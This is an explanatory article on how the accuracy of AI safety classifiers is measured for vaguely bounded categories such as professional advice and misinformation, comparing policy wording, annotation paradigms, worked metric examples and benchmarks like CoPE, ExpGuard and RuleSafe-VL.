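# Measuring the accuracy of safety classifiers on professional advice, misinformation and other hard-to-define categories

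## Safety classifiers, written policies and what accuracy means

A safety classifier is a machine-learning model that decides whether a piece of text breaks a written policy. The policy lists the prohibited categories, such as violent crime, hate or sexual content, and describes what belongs in each. Social networks run safety classifiers on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on users' messages and the chatbot's replies. A classifier built for chatbots is also called a guard model.

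Professional advice and misinformation have less clear boundaries than some other categories, and two careful people can apply the same rule to the same text and label it differently. A classifier's accuracy is its rate of agreement with labels that someone has decided to treat as correct, so if those labels are unreliable, the accuracy figure is too.

### What goes in and what comes out

Meta's Llama Guard models are a typical example. In the template from Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, the developer gives the model a numbered list of categories and a conversation, and asks it to classify only the last turn. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line.

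That one word is based on a probability. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, the page for one version of the model, uses the probability of the first token of the answer (a token is a word or a fragment of one) as the probability that the text is unsafe. The developer then sets a threshold and flags whatever scores above it. According to mozilla.ai's documentation page *DuoGuard*, the smaller open classifier of that name produces a separate probability for each of twelve categories, including specialised advice, and by default a text fails if any of them is above 0.5. A developer can raise this threshold to 0.9 to reduce false alarms or lower it to 0.2 to reduce misses, so the same model can give different verdicts on the same text.

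### Two ways to build a classifier

The older way to build a safety classifier is to collect thousands of examples, label each one as safe or unsafe under a policy, and train a model on them. As OpenAI pointed out in *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), such a classifier is never given the policy itself. It infers the boundary between safe and unsafe from what the unsafe examples have in common. It can therefore learn any quirk in the labels, and it has to be retrained when the policy changes.

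The newer approach is to give a reasoning model the policy when it classifies content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and a piece of content and returns a verdict with its reasoning, so a change to a rule takes effect on the next item. In its *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), OpenAI recommends a policy of roughly 400 to 600 tokens with four parts: instructions, definitions, criteria, and short examples close to the boundary. The developer can ask for a bare 0 or 1, a category code, or a verdict with a brief rationale. The output may not include a probability to set a threshold on, in which case the developer has to control strictness through the policy's wording. For instance, OpenAI's sample spam policy classes "very low confidence signals" of spam as permitted content. OpenAI also advises policy writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending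 ambiguous cases to a person.

Classifiers trained on labelled examples are still useful alongside models that read a written policy. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slow and expensive to run. For its internal version of the tool, the company therefore uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the content worth a closer look. Human labels are also still needed for training and testing. OpenAI trained the internal version by rewarding it for matching the judgements of human experts. It scored gpt-oss-safeguard against a gold set, which is a set of items with reference labels from policy experts (the people who write a policy or have the training to give authoritative rulings under it). The model saw several policies at once, and an item counted as correct only if the model matched the gold label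 under every policy.

### Scoring a classifier

Suppose a test set contains 200 chatbot answers. According to the reference labels, 100 break the policy and 100 do not. The results below are invented.

| | Reference label: violates | Reference label: permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier flags | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Classifier passes | 20 | 90 | 110 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Five measures come out of this table.

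- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly break the policy: 80 / 90 = 88.9%.
- Recall is the share of violating items that the classifier flags: 80 / 100 = 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which sits closer to the lower of the two: 2 × 0.889 × 0.80 / (0.889 + 0.80) = 84.2%.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted items that the classifier wrongly flags: 10 / 100 = 10%.
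- Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. Classifier and reference agree on 170 of 200 items, or 0.85. Chance alone would give (0.45 × 0.50) + (0.55 × 0.50) = 0.50, because the classifier flags 45% of items and the reference labels condemn 50%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

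Moving the threshold changes nearly all of these figures without changing the model. If a stricter setting flags only 60 of the violating items and 2 of the permitted ones, precision rises to 96.8% and recall drops to 60%, which lowers F1 to 74.1%. Precision also depends on the mix of the test set, and it falls steeply when violations are rare, even if recall and the false positive rate don't change.

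Precision, recall and the false positive rate depend on which side counts as the reference. If the rows and columns of the first table are swapped, so that the classifier's verdicts become the reference, precision and recall exchange values and the false positive rate rises from 10% to 18.2%. Kappa stays at 0.70 and F1 at 84.2% because both treat the two sides alike, so either can describe how well two raters agree when neither is the reference. The 80% figure is the classifier's recall only if the labels in the columns are taken as correct.

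The same condition applies to published scores. In the *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, Meta reports a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% on English text, averaged over thirteen categories with equal weight. With that recall and false positive rate, a balanced test set would give an F1 of about 77%, so violating items were probably a minority in Meta's test, though averages over categories do not convert exactly. Meta did not compare the model with competitors' models, explaining that those models typically follow other policies.

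A result in *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that Meta's point was reasonable. The paper introduces ExpGuard, a guard model for finance, medicine and law, and a test set of 2,275 items from those fields. OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made classifier, got an F1 of 0.5% on the prompts in that set, compared with 79.0% on a test set that OpenAI had published. ExpGuard scored 93.3% on the new prompts, though it was trained on data from the same pipeline. Choi and colleagues attribute the near-zero scores to severe limitations of ready-made tools on specialised content. That may be part of the reason, but a classifier built to find hate, violence and sexual content will also pass a politely worded question about hiding losses because its policy has no rule against one.

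### What the categories are called, and what they cover

ExpGuard's thirteen harm categories include "Unqualified Professional Advice" and "Misinformation & Disinformation". Of the 58,928 items in the full dataset, only 1,330 fall under advice, most of them medical, and 316 under misinformation. Three language models voted on the labels, using instructions that named the categories without defining them. "Unqualified" could mean that the adviser has no licence, that the person asking has no training, or that the advice comes without caveats. One item was a question about how to apply pressure to the wrist in Durkan's test, a check for carpal tunnel syndrome. Two of the models labelled it as unqualified advice because an untrained person might do the test badly. The third treated it as an ordinary question about a medical procedure and labelled it harmless.

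*AEGIS2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, uses the names "Unauthorized Advice" and "Political/Misinformation/Conspiracy" instead. Neither category was in the core list that annotators started from. The researchers added both afterwards, as part of a group of nine finer categories based largely on notes that annotators had typed in when nothing on the list fitted. "Unauthorized" refers to a lack of permission, while "unqualified" refers to a lack of competence. Combining politics and misinformation in one category also leaves it unclear how to label a political statement that is contentious but true.

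The most explicit definition comes from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its standard, which has twelve hazard categories, including "specialized advice" on financial, medical, legal or electoral matters. Such advice violates the standard only if it lacks a disclaimer, such as a suggestion to consult a professional. A response may also violate the standard by stating that a dangerous activity is categorically safe. Annotators are instructed not to judge whether the advice is accurate. The standard has no general category for misinformation. The closest is defamation, which covers verifiably false statements likely to injure a living person's reputation.

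Meta based Llama Guard 4 on the MLCommons list, but Meta's wording differs in ways that change which responses count as violations. Meta defines specialised advice as any response that contains specialised financial, medical or legal advice, and makes no exception for disclaimers. It also has a separate category for elections, limited to factually incorrect information. A chatbot answer that gives the correct closing time of the polls without a disclaimer or link violates the MLCommons standard but not Meta's elections category, and the reverse is true of an answer that gives the wrong time with a disclaimer.

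AI companies' own rules on professional advice are different again, because they regulate what customers do. The version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) that took effect on 20 November prohibits customers from making AI tools that give other people "tailored advice that requires a license, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". The earlier wording, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, banned the "provision" of such advice and gave legal and medical advice as examples. A reader could have taken that to cover someone asking ChatGPT about their own prescription, whereas the new text is aimed at whoever builds or offers the tool. OpenAI's summary of the changes, *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026), lists clarified "requirements for high-stakes uses" and does not mention the advice rule by name.

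Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed. It dates from 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *anthropic api usage policy*, a third-party tracker page. Customers who use Anthropic's models to recommend or adjust a medication, "including dose", must have a qualified person review the recommendation before it reaches the individual, and must tell that individual that AI was involved. General information is exempt unless someone applies it to the individual's circumstances. A separate rule forbids creating or spreading "false or misleading information related to medical, health, or science issues".

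### Three reasons why a boundary is unclear

A user might ask a chatbot, "How much ibuprofen can I take for my back?", and the chatbot might reply with a maximum daily dose for adults. Another user might ask for a paragraph explaining that a daily glass of red wine protects the heart, a claim on which researchers have disagreed for decades. Both cases are hard to label, for three separate reasons.

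Vague wording is the most familiar problem. The ibuprofen answer gives a figure in response to a question about the user's own back, but the figure is the same for every adult. The rule's wording doesn't settle whether the answer is "tailored" or whether the chatbot has applied general information to an individual's circumstances, so two policy experts could know everything about the exchange and still disagree. In the wine case the vague word is "misleading", because a paragraph might report real studies accurately but leave out the ones that point the other way.

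Missing context about the user is a separate problem that more precise wording does not solve. The person asking about ibuprofen may be a nurse, or may have a kidney disease that makes the usual maximum dose dangerous. The chatbot may belong to a clinic where a pharmacist checks every reply before it is sent. OpenAI and Anthropic both include a professional's involvement in their rules, but a classifier that sees only the text of a conversation cannot check whether a professional is involved. Likewise, the paragraph about wine could be an advertisement, or a teacher's example of a weak argument for students to critique.

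The correct label can also depend on missing facts about the world. Under a policy where the accuracy of a dose matters, someone has to know whether the dose in the reply is right. The label for the wine claim depends almost entirely on the state of the evidence, and one that was defensible ten years ago may not be today. Meta acknowledges that fully judging three of its categories, defamation, intellectual property and elections, may require up-to-date factual knowledge. It recommends more complex systems than Llama Guard 4 alone for uses where these hazards matter a great deal.

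A policy writer can remove much of this difficulty with a simple rule. Under the MLCommons rule, a rater needs no medical knowledge or information about the user to judge the ibuprofen answer. The answer contains advice, so the rater only has to check for a disclaimer. Raters should agree far more often on a rule like that, but it passes a dangerously wrong dose that comes with a disclaimer and fails a correct dose that lacks one. Whether this is acceptable depends on the policy intent, meaning what the policy writer wanted the rule to catch and allow. A classifier could score high against these labels even if the rule doesn't match that intent.

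Someone still has to decide how to count items that fall on an unclear boundary. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues report that MLCommons' guidance is to assume benign intent when a text is truly ambiguous, and to flag it for further review if the annotator cannot decide. In Aegis 2.0, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues gave annotators a third label, "Needs Caution", and let users of the data decide whether to treat those items as safe or unsafe. This choice can change a classifier's score even though the classifier stays the same. Suppose that 10 of the 20 violations the classifier missed in the invented table are ambiguous. Recall is 80% and F1 is 84.2% if they count as violations, but both rise to 88.9% if they count as permitted.

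Researchers and practitioners disagree about which labels should fill the columns of such a table. Some think the policy determines the label, so that once the rules are precise enough, every item has a correct answer that any careful reader can find. Others treat human judgement as the standard. They think a label is right to the extent that suitable people would give it, and that a score should also reflect how much those people disagree. Still others hold that labels for misinformation, at least, need outside evidence, because neither a policy's text nor a vote among raters can establish whether a claim is true.

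## The view that a precise policy fixes the right label

Suppose two raters disagree about the ibuprofen answer under a rule against "tailored" medical advice. People who think the policy determines the label regard it as a mistake to settle this by asking more raters and taking the majority label, because the rule stays unclear and the next question about a dose will split the raters again. They would instead look for the cause of the disagreement. If one rater misapplied the rule, that rater needs more training. If the rule doesn't settle the case, its author needs to add a sentence. After enough of these repairs, any careful reader should reach the same label, and a classifier's accuracy can be measured by how often it gives that label.

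There are good reasons to think that a precise policy fixes the right label. A crude joke about a nationality may break a tutoring site's rules but be acceptable on a comedy forum, so it has no correct label until someone specifies the policy. Users can also read a written rule and object to it, but they can't inspect raters' instincts. Large platforms already work roughly this way. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) point out in *CoPE* that platforms mostly forbid frontline reviewers to use their own discretion, and write rules that leave as little as possible to individual judgement.

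### Prescriptive and descriptive annotation

Researchers who study labelled data call this idea prescriptive annotation, a term from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). The creator of a prescriptive dataset writes guidelines that express one belief about, say, what counts as hateful, and asks raters to apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, the creator asks raters for their own opinions and treats the labels as survey responses. Röttger and colleagues thought that a company enforcing a content policy needs prescriptive labels, though they did not think either approach was better in general.

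When raters disagree in a descriptive dataset, they may hold different opinions, which the dataset is meant to capture, or a rater may have been careless, and the labels alone don't show which. In a prescriptive dataset, disagreement is "a call to action" because either the raters misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines were inadequate.

Röttger and colleagues illustrated the difference with an experiment in which three groups of 20 raters labeled the same 200 Twitter posts. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group used detailed guidelines to judge whether each post met the criteria for hate speech. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition. Agreement was high only in the second group, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.78, compared with 0.20 in the first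 group and 0.15 in the third.

The last figure is probably the most useful for policy writers. A short definition produced no more agreement than asking raters for their opinions, which suggests that raters given a definition still relied on their own views. This is a bad sign for ExpGuard, whose raters had no definitions, although they were language models rather than people.

The experiment measured whether raters agreed with each other, not whether the people who wrote the guidelines would have accepted the labels. Twenty people can follow the same detailed rule and all choose a label that its writers did not want. Röttger and colleagues also acknowledge that guidelines never cover every case, so raters have to use their own judgement on the rest.

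### Binocular labelling

CoPE (Content Policy Evaluator) is a classifier built on this view. Its lead developers are Samidh Chakrabarti, who used to run Facebook's civic integrity team, and Dave Willner, who led trust and safety at OpenAI, and they founded the company Zentropi to develop it. CoPE is a small language model that takes a policy and a text and outputs 1 if the text meets the policy's criteria for a violation and 0 if not.

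The method depends on determinate policies, meaning ones that independent readers apply to the same items with nearly the same results. Chakrabarti and colleagues set the threshold at an F1 of at least 0.9 between human readers. Reaching it depends largely on careful drafting. In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) advised policy writers to define every important term, split broad categories into small ones, and list what each category excludes as well as what it includes. If a hate speech policy doesn't list the protected groups, for instance, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group.

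An author who knows what a rule is supposed to mean can easily miss an ambiguity in it. Language models are also sensitive to small changes in a policy's wording, as Chakrabarti and colleagues note, citing *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, García and colleagues, 2025). Binocular labelling, a six-step procedure, uses that sensitivity to find unclear passages, because rewording a clear rule should not change the labels.

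1. The team drafts a policy by hand.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the draft, changing as much of the wording as it can while keeping the meaning. The team tidies up the result.
3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool that runs on GPT-4, labels a set of posts under the reworded policy and then labels the same posts again under the original.
4. The team sets aside every post that got the same label twice and reads only the mismatches. For each one, it keeps whichever label is the more faithful reading of the original policy.
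5. The team revises the original policy to remove the ambiguities it found, and goes back to step 2 with the new draft.
6. The loop ends when the F1 between the two sets of labels is above 0.9. After a last round of manual corrections, the labels become the reference.

The team has much less to read if it reviews only the posts on which the two versions of the policy disagree. Suppose each version flags 200 of 1,000 posts, and 180 posts are on both lists. F1 is then 2 × 180 / (200 + 200) = 0.9. The versions disagree on 20 + 20 = 40 posts, so the team reads 40 posts instead of 1,000.

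### Training on contradictory policies

Once the team has a determinate policy of moderate strictness on a topic, it writes four more that are stricter or more lenient. For some topics it then makes three to five small variants of each of the five, for example by removing one group from the list of protected groups. That gives roughly 15 to 25 policies on the topic. The same posts are labeled again under each policy. The training data contain about 60,000 labels, according to Zentropi's *CoPE-A* (2024), the model card for the first version.

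The contradictions are meant to force the model to use the policy's text. A post that mocks immigrants' accents breaks a hate speech policy that covers small everyday slights, but not one that covers only threats of violence. If half the policies in the training data prohibit the post and half allow it, a model that uses only the post can be right at most half the time. To do better, it has to account for the policy's wording, including changes as small as the omission of one group.

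This works only if each policy clearly determines the right label. Under a vague rule against "offensive content about protected groups", a model could get most labels right from general associations with offensiveness and learn little from the rule. Chakrabarti and colleagues add that as long as a policy is clear, whether it is wise or practical doesn't affect the training.

### CoPE's results

For testing, the team held back a random set of posts and a random set of policy variants from training. All figures below are percentages.

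| Category | Test set | CoPE precision | CoPE recall | CoPE F1 | GPT-4o F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | internal | 89 | 93 | 91 | 87 |
| Hate speech | Ethos (public) | 80 | 88 | 84 | 84 |
| Toxic speech | internal | 93 | 87 | 90 | 75 |
| Sexual content | internal | 96 | 83 | 89 | 82 |
| Self-harm | internal | 83 | 93 | 88 | 88 |
| Harassment | internal | 69 | 78 | 73 | 30 |

The paper also names violent threats and drug sales among the categories it evaluated, but gives no scores for them.

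These scores are impressive for a model that runs on a single consumer graphics card, but five of the six rows come from internal sets whose reference labels came from Zentropi's own labelling process. A high score on those sets shows that CoPE applies a new policy much as SafetyKit and the team would. On Ethos, the one outside set, CoPE loses its lead. It ties with GPT-4o at 84%, while Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, two classifiers with fixed categories, score 83% and 82%. However, Ethos has a single labelling standard, so it can't show whether CoPE is better at following unusual policies, which is its main purpose.

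Chakrabarti and colleagues had few alternatives, because most public benchmarks do not disclose the guidelines their raters followed. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open safety tools, wrote in May 2026 that practitioners still lack reliable benchmarks for safety models, and that the problem is harder when users bring their own policies.

CoPE's 73% on harassment could reflect inconsistent labels or the difficulty of the category, and Chakrabarti and colleagues leave open which. If a precise policy fixes the right label, then inconsistent labels suggest that this policy probably wasn't precise enough and that the 73% partly measures its defects, whereas sound labels mean that CoPE applies the policy badly. GPT-4o had no false positives on the same set but found only 17% of the violations, so it must have applied a very different standard from the one behind the reference labels.

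Later results give the training method some support. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B*, the model card for the successor released in May 2026, compares both versions with newer models on a relabelled internal test set. In the toxic speech category, which Zentropi defines narrowly as incivility towards other people in the same conversation, GPT-5.4 caught every violation, but only 41% of the posts it flagged were violations. Its F1 was 58%, compared with 77% for the original CoPE and 80% for its successor. GPT-5.4 probably relied too much on the everyday meaning of "toxic" and too little on the definition it was given, which is the error that contradictory training is meant to prevent.

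The original CoPE scored 81% for hate speech on the relabelled set, ten points below its score in the paper. The two sets may contain different items, so the whole drop can't be attributed to relabelling. But the drop does show how much a model's score can change when the same developer assembles a new reference set.

### Truth, intentions and advice

Chakrabarti and colleagues restricted their policies to what a reader can find in the text, leaving out criteria that require assessing whether a claim is true or inferring the author's intentions. Judging misinformation requires assessing truth, and judging disinformation, which usually means deliberate deception, also requires inferring intent. CoPE's scores are therefore no evidence that a precise policy can fix the label in either category. Zentropi prohibits uses that require "external fact verification" in its first model card, and warns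 in its second that the model cannot classify misinformation unless the context it receives defines it.

That exception suggests a more precise policy, which would list specific false claims, such as the claim that vaccines cause autism, and prohibit any text that asserts one of them. Readers would probably agree on the labels, since they would only have to compare the text with the list. But someone would still have to decide which claims are false. The policy would miss any false claim that nobody had listed yet, and it would still prohibit a listed claim after the evidence had changed. For the paragraph about red wine, the policy writer would have to take a side in a scientific dispute or leave the claim out.

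Chakrabarti and colleagues suggest that the 0.9 requirement may be valuable in itself, because it forces people to spell out criteria they had assumed everyone shared. This is a fair point about categories like harassment, but it applies less to misinformation, where the criterion (whether the claim is false) is often clear enough and the difficulty is finding out whether the claim meets it.

For professional advice, the MLCommons disclaimer rule could probably reach 0.9, and so could a rule against stating a dose in reply to a question about the user's own symptoms. A rule that depends on whether a licensed professional is involved could not, because readers would have to guess. The requirement therefore gives policy writers a reason to prefer rules about visible features of the text, whether or not those features are what makes advice dangerous.

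In *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, Willner (2026) expects that highly subjective categories may fall short of the threshold, and recommends the method where people can reasonably agree on what a policy means. His example is a classifier for requests to undress or sexualise real people in existing photos. He built it in about an hour using real requests from the social network X. It performed well on those requests, and he expected somewhat lower accuracy on a second, untried dataset. The method suits such requests because they can usually be recognised from their wording.

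### When both versions are wrong in the same way

Even for a category that suits the method, labels can be stable without being the ones the policy's author wanted. Suppose a policy writer wants to stop chatbots from giving risky personal medical advice, and writes "Flag any text that states how much of a medicine to take." A model rewrites this as "Mark content that gives the dosage of a drug." Both versions flag a quotation from a packet leaflet, which the writer would have allowed. Both miss a reply that urges a heart patient to stop taking blood thinners, which the writer badly wanted to catch. The two sets of labels match perfectly, so F1 is 1.0 and the team has no disagreements to review. The procedure has tested reliability, meaning whether repeated readings agree, but not whether those readings match the policy's intent.

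SafetyKit reads both versions. If GPT-4 misinterprets a term in the original, it may well misinterpret a close paraphrase in the same way. An F1 of 0.9 between two readings by one tool is therefore weaker evidence than the same score between independent people, which Chakrabarti and colleagues use to define a determinate policy.

Human review of the mismatches partly answers this objection. The reviewers belong to the team that wrote the policy, so a disputed post may well show them that the wording doesn't say what they meant, and they can then revise it. But they ask only which label is more faithful to the text, and they review only the mismatches. In the invented example above, if the policy was wrong in the same way in both versions for 30 of the 960 matching posts, nobody would read those 30.

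*Using GPT-4 for content moderation* (OpenAI, 2023), which credits Willner among others, describes an earlier procedure that deals with this better. Policy experts first label a small gold set. GPT-4 then labels the same items from the policy without seeing the experts' answers, and the experts use the discrepancies to clarify the policy. Because people who know the policy's intent label the items separately from the model, the packet leaflet would show up as a mismatch. The method takes more expert time per item, and it can only reveal problems that appear in the gold set.

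It also gives up part of the view. If an expert's label can show that the text is wrong, the text is not the final authority on what is correct. Zentropi's own advice also puts the labels first. The newer CoPE scored 81% on sexual content, where the older one had scored 95%, and Zentropi suggests that users can address this by writing a policy that is "well-matched to your golden dataset", which means adjusting the wording to reproduce the dataset's labels.

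A defender could reply that intent matters while people are drafting a rule, but only the text matters once they have adopted it. This seems fair to users, who can only follow rules they can read. But it makes the quality of the policy a separate question from the accuracy of the classifier.

A safeguard that takes less work is to also read a random sample of the matching items. If reviewers check 300 and find no mistakes, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the matches are wrong. They must judge the sample against the policy's intent, because if they checked it against the text, they would let the leaflet through again.

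### Cases that a policy leaves open

To build *RuleSafe-VL*, a benchmark for models that moderate images with accompanying text, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected four provisional judgements on each case, two from GPT-5.5 and two from Claude 4.6. They sent every case with any disagreement to experts, who ruled on 1,161 cases, including some ties, and confirmed the majority label in only 651. The researchers also audited 300 items on which the judgements matched, looking for errors that the models shared.

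Unlike CoPE, the benchmark also allows the answer that a case can't be decided without more information. Lu and colleagues took public rules on nudity, dangerous behaviour and graphic injury from platforms including Meta, YouTube, Reddit and TikTok. They broke these down into 93 small conditions and 92 relations between conditions, such as an exception that overrides a ban. A case is decidable if the conditions it meets lead to exactly one outcome. It is underdetermined if a missing fact about the audience or purpose could change the outcome, as when a picture of a wound might be part of a medical lesson or meant to shock. Of the 2,166 cases, 1,248 are underdetermined by design. In a later task, the model receives the missing fact and must give a final label.

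CoPE has to output 0 or 1 for such a case, but Chakrabarti and colleagues note that platforms' rules for human reviewers often include instructions on when to pass a case to someone else.

The extra answer keeps the view but qualifies it, so that the policy fixes the label only for a reader who has the relevant facts. The extra answer covers missing context but not vague wording, because Lu and colleagues removed any case for which the experts could not settle on a stable reading. On the remaining cases, two experts who had not ruled on them earlier achieved a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each label) of 88.9% at telling decidable from underdetermined cases, and 91.5% at giving the outcome once they had the context. That is about the level of agreement that CoPE's developers ask for, although the removals must have helped.

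Models did much worse at identifying cases with too little information to decide. The best of the ten scored 64.5%, and several almost always gave a decision anyway. Gemini 3.1 identified between 4% and 13% of these cases, depending on the topic. Giving the models rules already broken down into conditions raised scores by at most 5.5 points, and it lowered GPT-5.4's score. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

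Lu and colleagues did not test professional advice, but the ibuprofen answer shows what would happen if they did. It is underdetermined under OpenAI's rule, as is nearly every other chatbot answer about a dose, because the conversation rarely shows whether a pharmacist is checking the replies. A classifier that marked all these answers as underdetermined would be correct but would not help anyone decide what to block. The developer usually knows whether a pharmacist checks the replies and could add this to the classifier's policy. If a pharmacist does check them, the answer is probably permitted. If not, the label still depends on what "tailored" means, which more context will not settle.

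## The view that human judgements are the standard

Some people think a classifier should be measured against the spread of human judgements. Suppose five suitable people read a rule against tailored medical advice, and three of them say that the ibuprofen answer breaks it. On their view, 60% of suitable people object to the answer, and no further fact settles whether it is a violation. A classifier should therefore get credit in proportion to how many of those people it agrees with. Someone who thinks a precise policy determines the label would instead look for the sentence missing from the rule.

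Research on disagreement among raters gives this view some support. Most datasets keep one label per item, usually the majority's, and treat dissent as noise. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a paper on detecting sexism in Arabic, summarises earlier work that challenges this practice. In that work, people judging whether one sentence follows from another kept disagreeing as researchers collected more ratings, and noise alone could not explain the disagreement. In more subjective tasks, raters' beliefs and identities affect what they find offensive.

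### When a majority vote is a fair reference

The mathematical case for the view starts with two tests of the setting. The first is objectivity, meaning that each item has one true label, whatever raters think of it. For example, a biopsy can eventually confirm whether a scan shows a tumour, but no similar check can establish whether a joke was too crude for a forum.

The second is equanimity, meaning that an error is equally bad on a clear item and a borderline one. This holds for a missed tumour, which is as deadly when radiologists are split as when they all see it. It does not hold for a forum, where removing a post that 95% of members find acceptable angers nearly everyone, while removing one that 55% find acceptable pleases almost as many people as it angers.

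The two tests lead to a short decision tree.

1. If a true label exists and someone can obtain it, even for a sample of items, use it.
2. If a true label exists but is out of reach, and errors cost the same on clear and borderline items, a majority vote can stand in for it, with caution.
3. If either test fails, score the classifier against one rater at a time and average the scores.

Arithmetic explains the third step. Let *s* be the share of suitable people who say that an item breaks the rule. A classifier that flags the item agrees with a share *s* of them, and one that passes it agrees with 1 − *s*. A classifier that sides with the minority therefore scores lower than one that sides with the majority by the difference between these shares, which is 1 on a 5–0 split and 0.2 on a 3–2 split. If classifiers are scored against the majority vote instead, the difference is 1 in both cases.

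This can change which classifier looks better. In the invented example below, five raters judged five chatbot answers under a rule against personal professional advice.

| Chatbot answer | Raters who say it violates | Classifier A | Raters who agree with A | Classifier B | Raters who agree with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells a heart patient to stop taking blood thinners | 5 | passes | 0 | flags | 5 |
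| Explains what high blood pressure is | 0 | passes | 5 | passes | 5 |
| Gives a maximum ibuprofen dose for the user's back | 3 | flags | 3 | passes | 2 |
| Says which of two pension funds suits a 60-year-old | 3 | flags | 3 | passes | 2 |
| Lists common grounds for contesting a parking fine | 2 | passes | 3 | passes | 3 |

A matches the majority vote on four of the five answers (80%) and B on three (60%), so A scores higher. When each rater's label is counted separately, B scores higher, matching 17 of the 25 labels (68%) to A's 14 (56%). A's only error is on the answer about blood thinners, which all five raters condemned. Both of B's errors are on answers where one rater changing their vote would have made B right.

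The reversal can also occur with far more than five items. Suppose that 90% of people would flag each item in 35% of a large test set, and that 30% would flag each of the remaining items. A classifier that flags everything agrees with a random person 51% of the time, and one that flags nothing agrees 49% of the time. Against the majority vote of three raters, the first scores 48.1% and the second 51.9%. Larger panels widen the second classifier's lead, even though it agrees less often with a random person.

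One randomly chosen rater per item is enough for an unbiased score, and averaging over more raters only reduces random variation in the score. A team with a budget of 1,000 labels will therefore usually learn more by labelling 1,000 items once than by labelling 200 items five times. A measure such as F1 makes sense only for a whole set of items, so the team calculates it once per rater and then averages the results.

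### When a true label exists but nobody has it

Many people would say that a misinformation label has a correct value, and that perhaps an advice label does too, if the people who wrote the policy would all give the same ruling. On this view, raters can be wrong, and a classifier's accuracy measured against their labels can be badly misleading.

When the reference labels contain errors, a perfect classifier and one that is right on only 80% of items can get the same score. Suppose there are two possible labels and the reference is right on 90 of 100 items. The perfect classifier disagrees with the reference on the other 10 and scores 90%. The second classifier is wrong on 20 items, including the 10 that the reference gets wrong. It agrees with the reference on those 10 and on the 80 items that both label correctly, so it also scores 90%.

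Knowing that the reference is 90% right does not help. Let *a* be the classifier's true error rate, *e* the reference's error rate, and *b* the share of items on which both are wrong. Their agreement is

1 − *a* − *e* + 2*b*.

With agreement of 0.9 and *e* of 0.1, this reduces to *a* = 2*b*. Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 0.1, the classifier's true accuracy can be anything from 80% to 100%. If the two sets of errors are independent, *b* equals *a* × *e*, and the accuracy is 100%. If the classifier repeats every mistake in the reference, the accuracy is 80%. Neither assumption can be checked from the labels alone, so any correction depends on a guess about how far the errors coincide, unless someone obtains true labels for a sample.

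For safety classifiers, the pessimistic guess is often more plausible. Developers tend to train and test on labels from the same source, as Choi and colleagues did with ExpGuard, so a misreading common among the raters will probably also appear in the classifier.

Adding raters reduces the effect of random errors, but slowly. In one simulation, a classifier was right on 99% of items, while raters erred on 20% of true violations and 30% of permitted items. The classifier agreed with a single rater 74% of the time and with the majority of five raters 88% of the time, still far below 99%. A larger panel can also rank classifiers in the wrong order. In another constructed case, two classifiers had true accuracies of 74% and 64%. Scoring them against a single rater ranked them correctly and scoring them against the majority of three reversed the order, both very narrowly. These cases are contrived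 and the reversals tiny, but a team without the true labels can't know whether its own results are affected in the same way.

### Measuring a classifier in raters

A classifier scored against individual raters' labels cannot reach 100% when the raters disagree. In the example with five answers, the highest possible score is 76%, because a classifier that always sided with the majority would match only 19 of the 25 labels. Two raters picked at random agree on an answer 64% of the time on average, so B, at 68%, does slightly better than a single rater, and A, at 56%, does worse.

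Rater equivalence extends this comparison to groups. It is the smallest number of raters whose combined judgement would score as well as the classifier. Calculating it takes four steps.

1. Collect several labels for every item and set one rater's labels aside as the reference.
2. Combine the labels of *k* other raters into a prediction for each item, and score the predictions against the reference.
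3. Repeat this for many random choices of raters and for *k* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Plotting the average score against *k* gives the power curve, which normally rises and then flattens.
4. Score the classifier against the same reference labels, and find the point where the power curve reaches its score.

Rater equivalence need not be a whole number. A value of 1.96 corresponds to a panel with two raters on 96% of items and one on the rest.

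The result depends heavily on how the raters' labels are combined. If two raters out of two flag an item, simple counting gives a 100% chance that the next rater will flag it too, which is far too confident. A better method uses the labels on other items. If two flags and one pass were followed by another flag 90% of the time elsewhere, it predicts 90% for an item with those labels. A crude method makes human panels look less accurate, so the classifier looks better by comparison. The paper that introduced rater equivalence tested how well net votes on Reddit predict which of two images people prefer. The votes were equivalent to 2.39 raters with the better method and 11.41 with simple counting.

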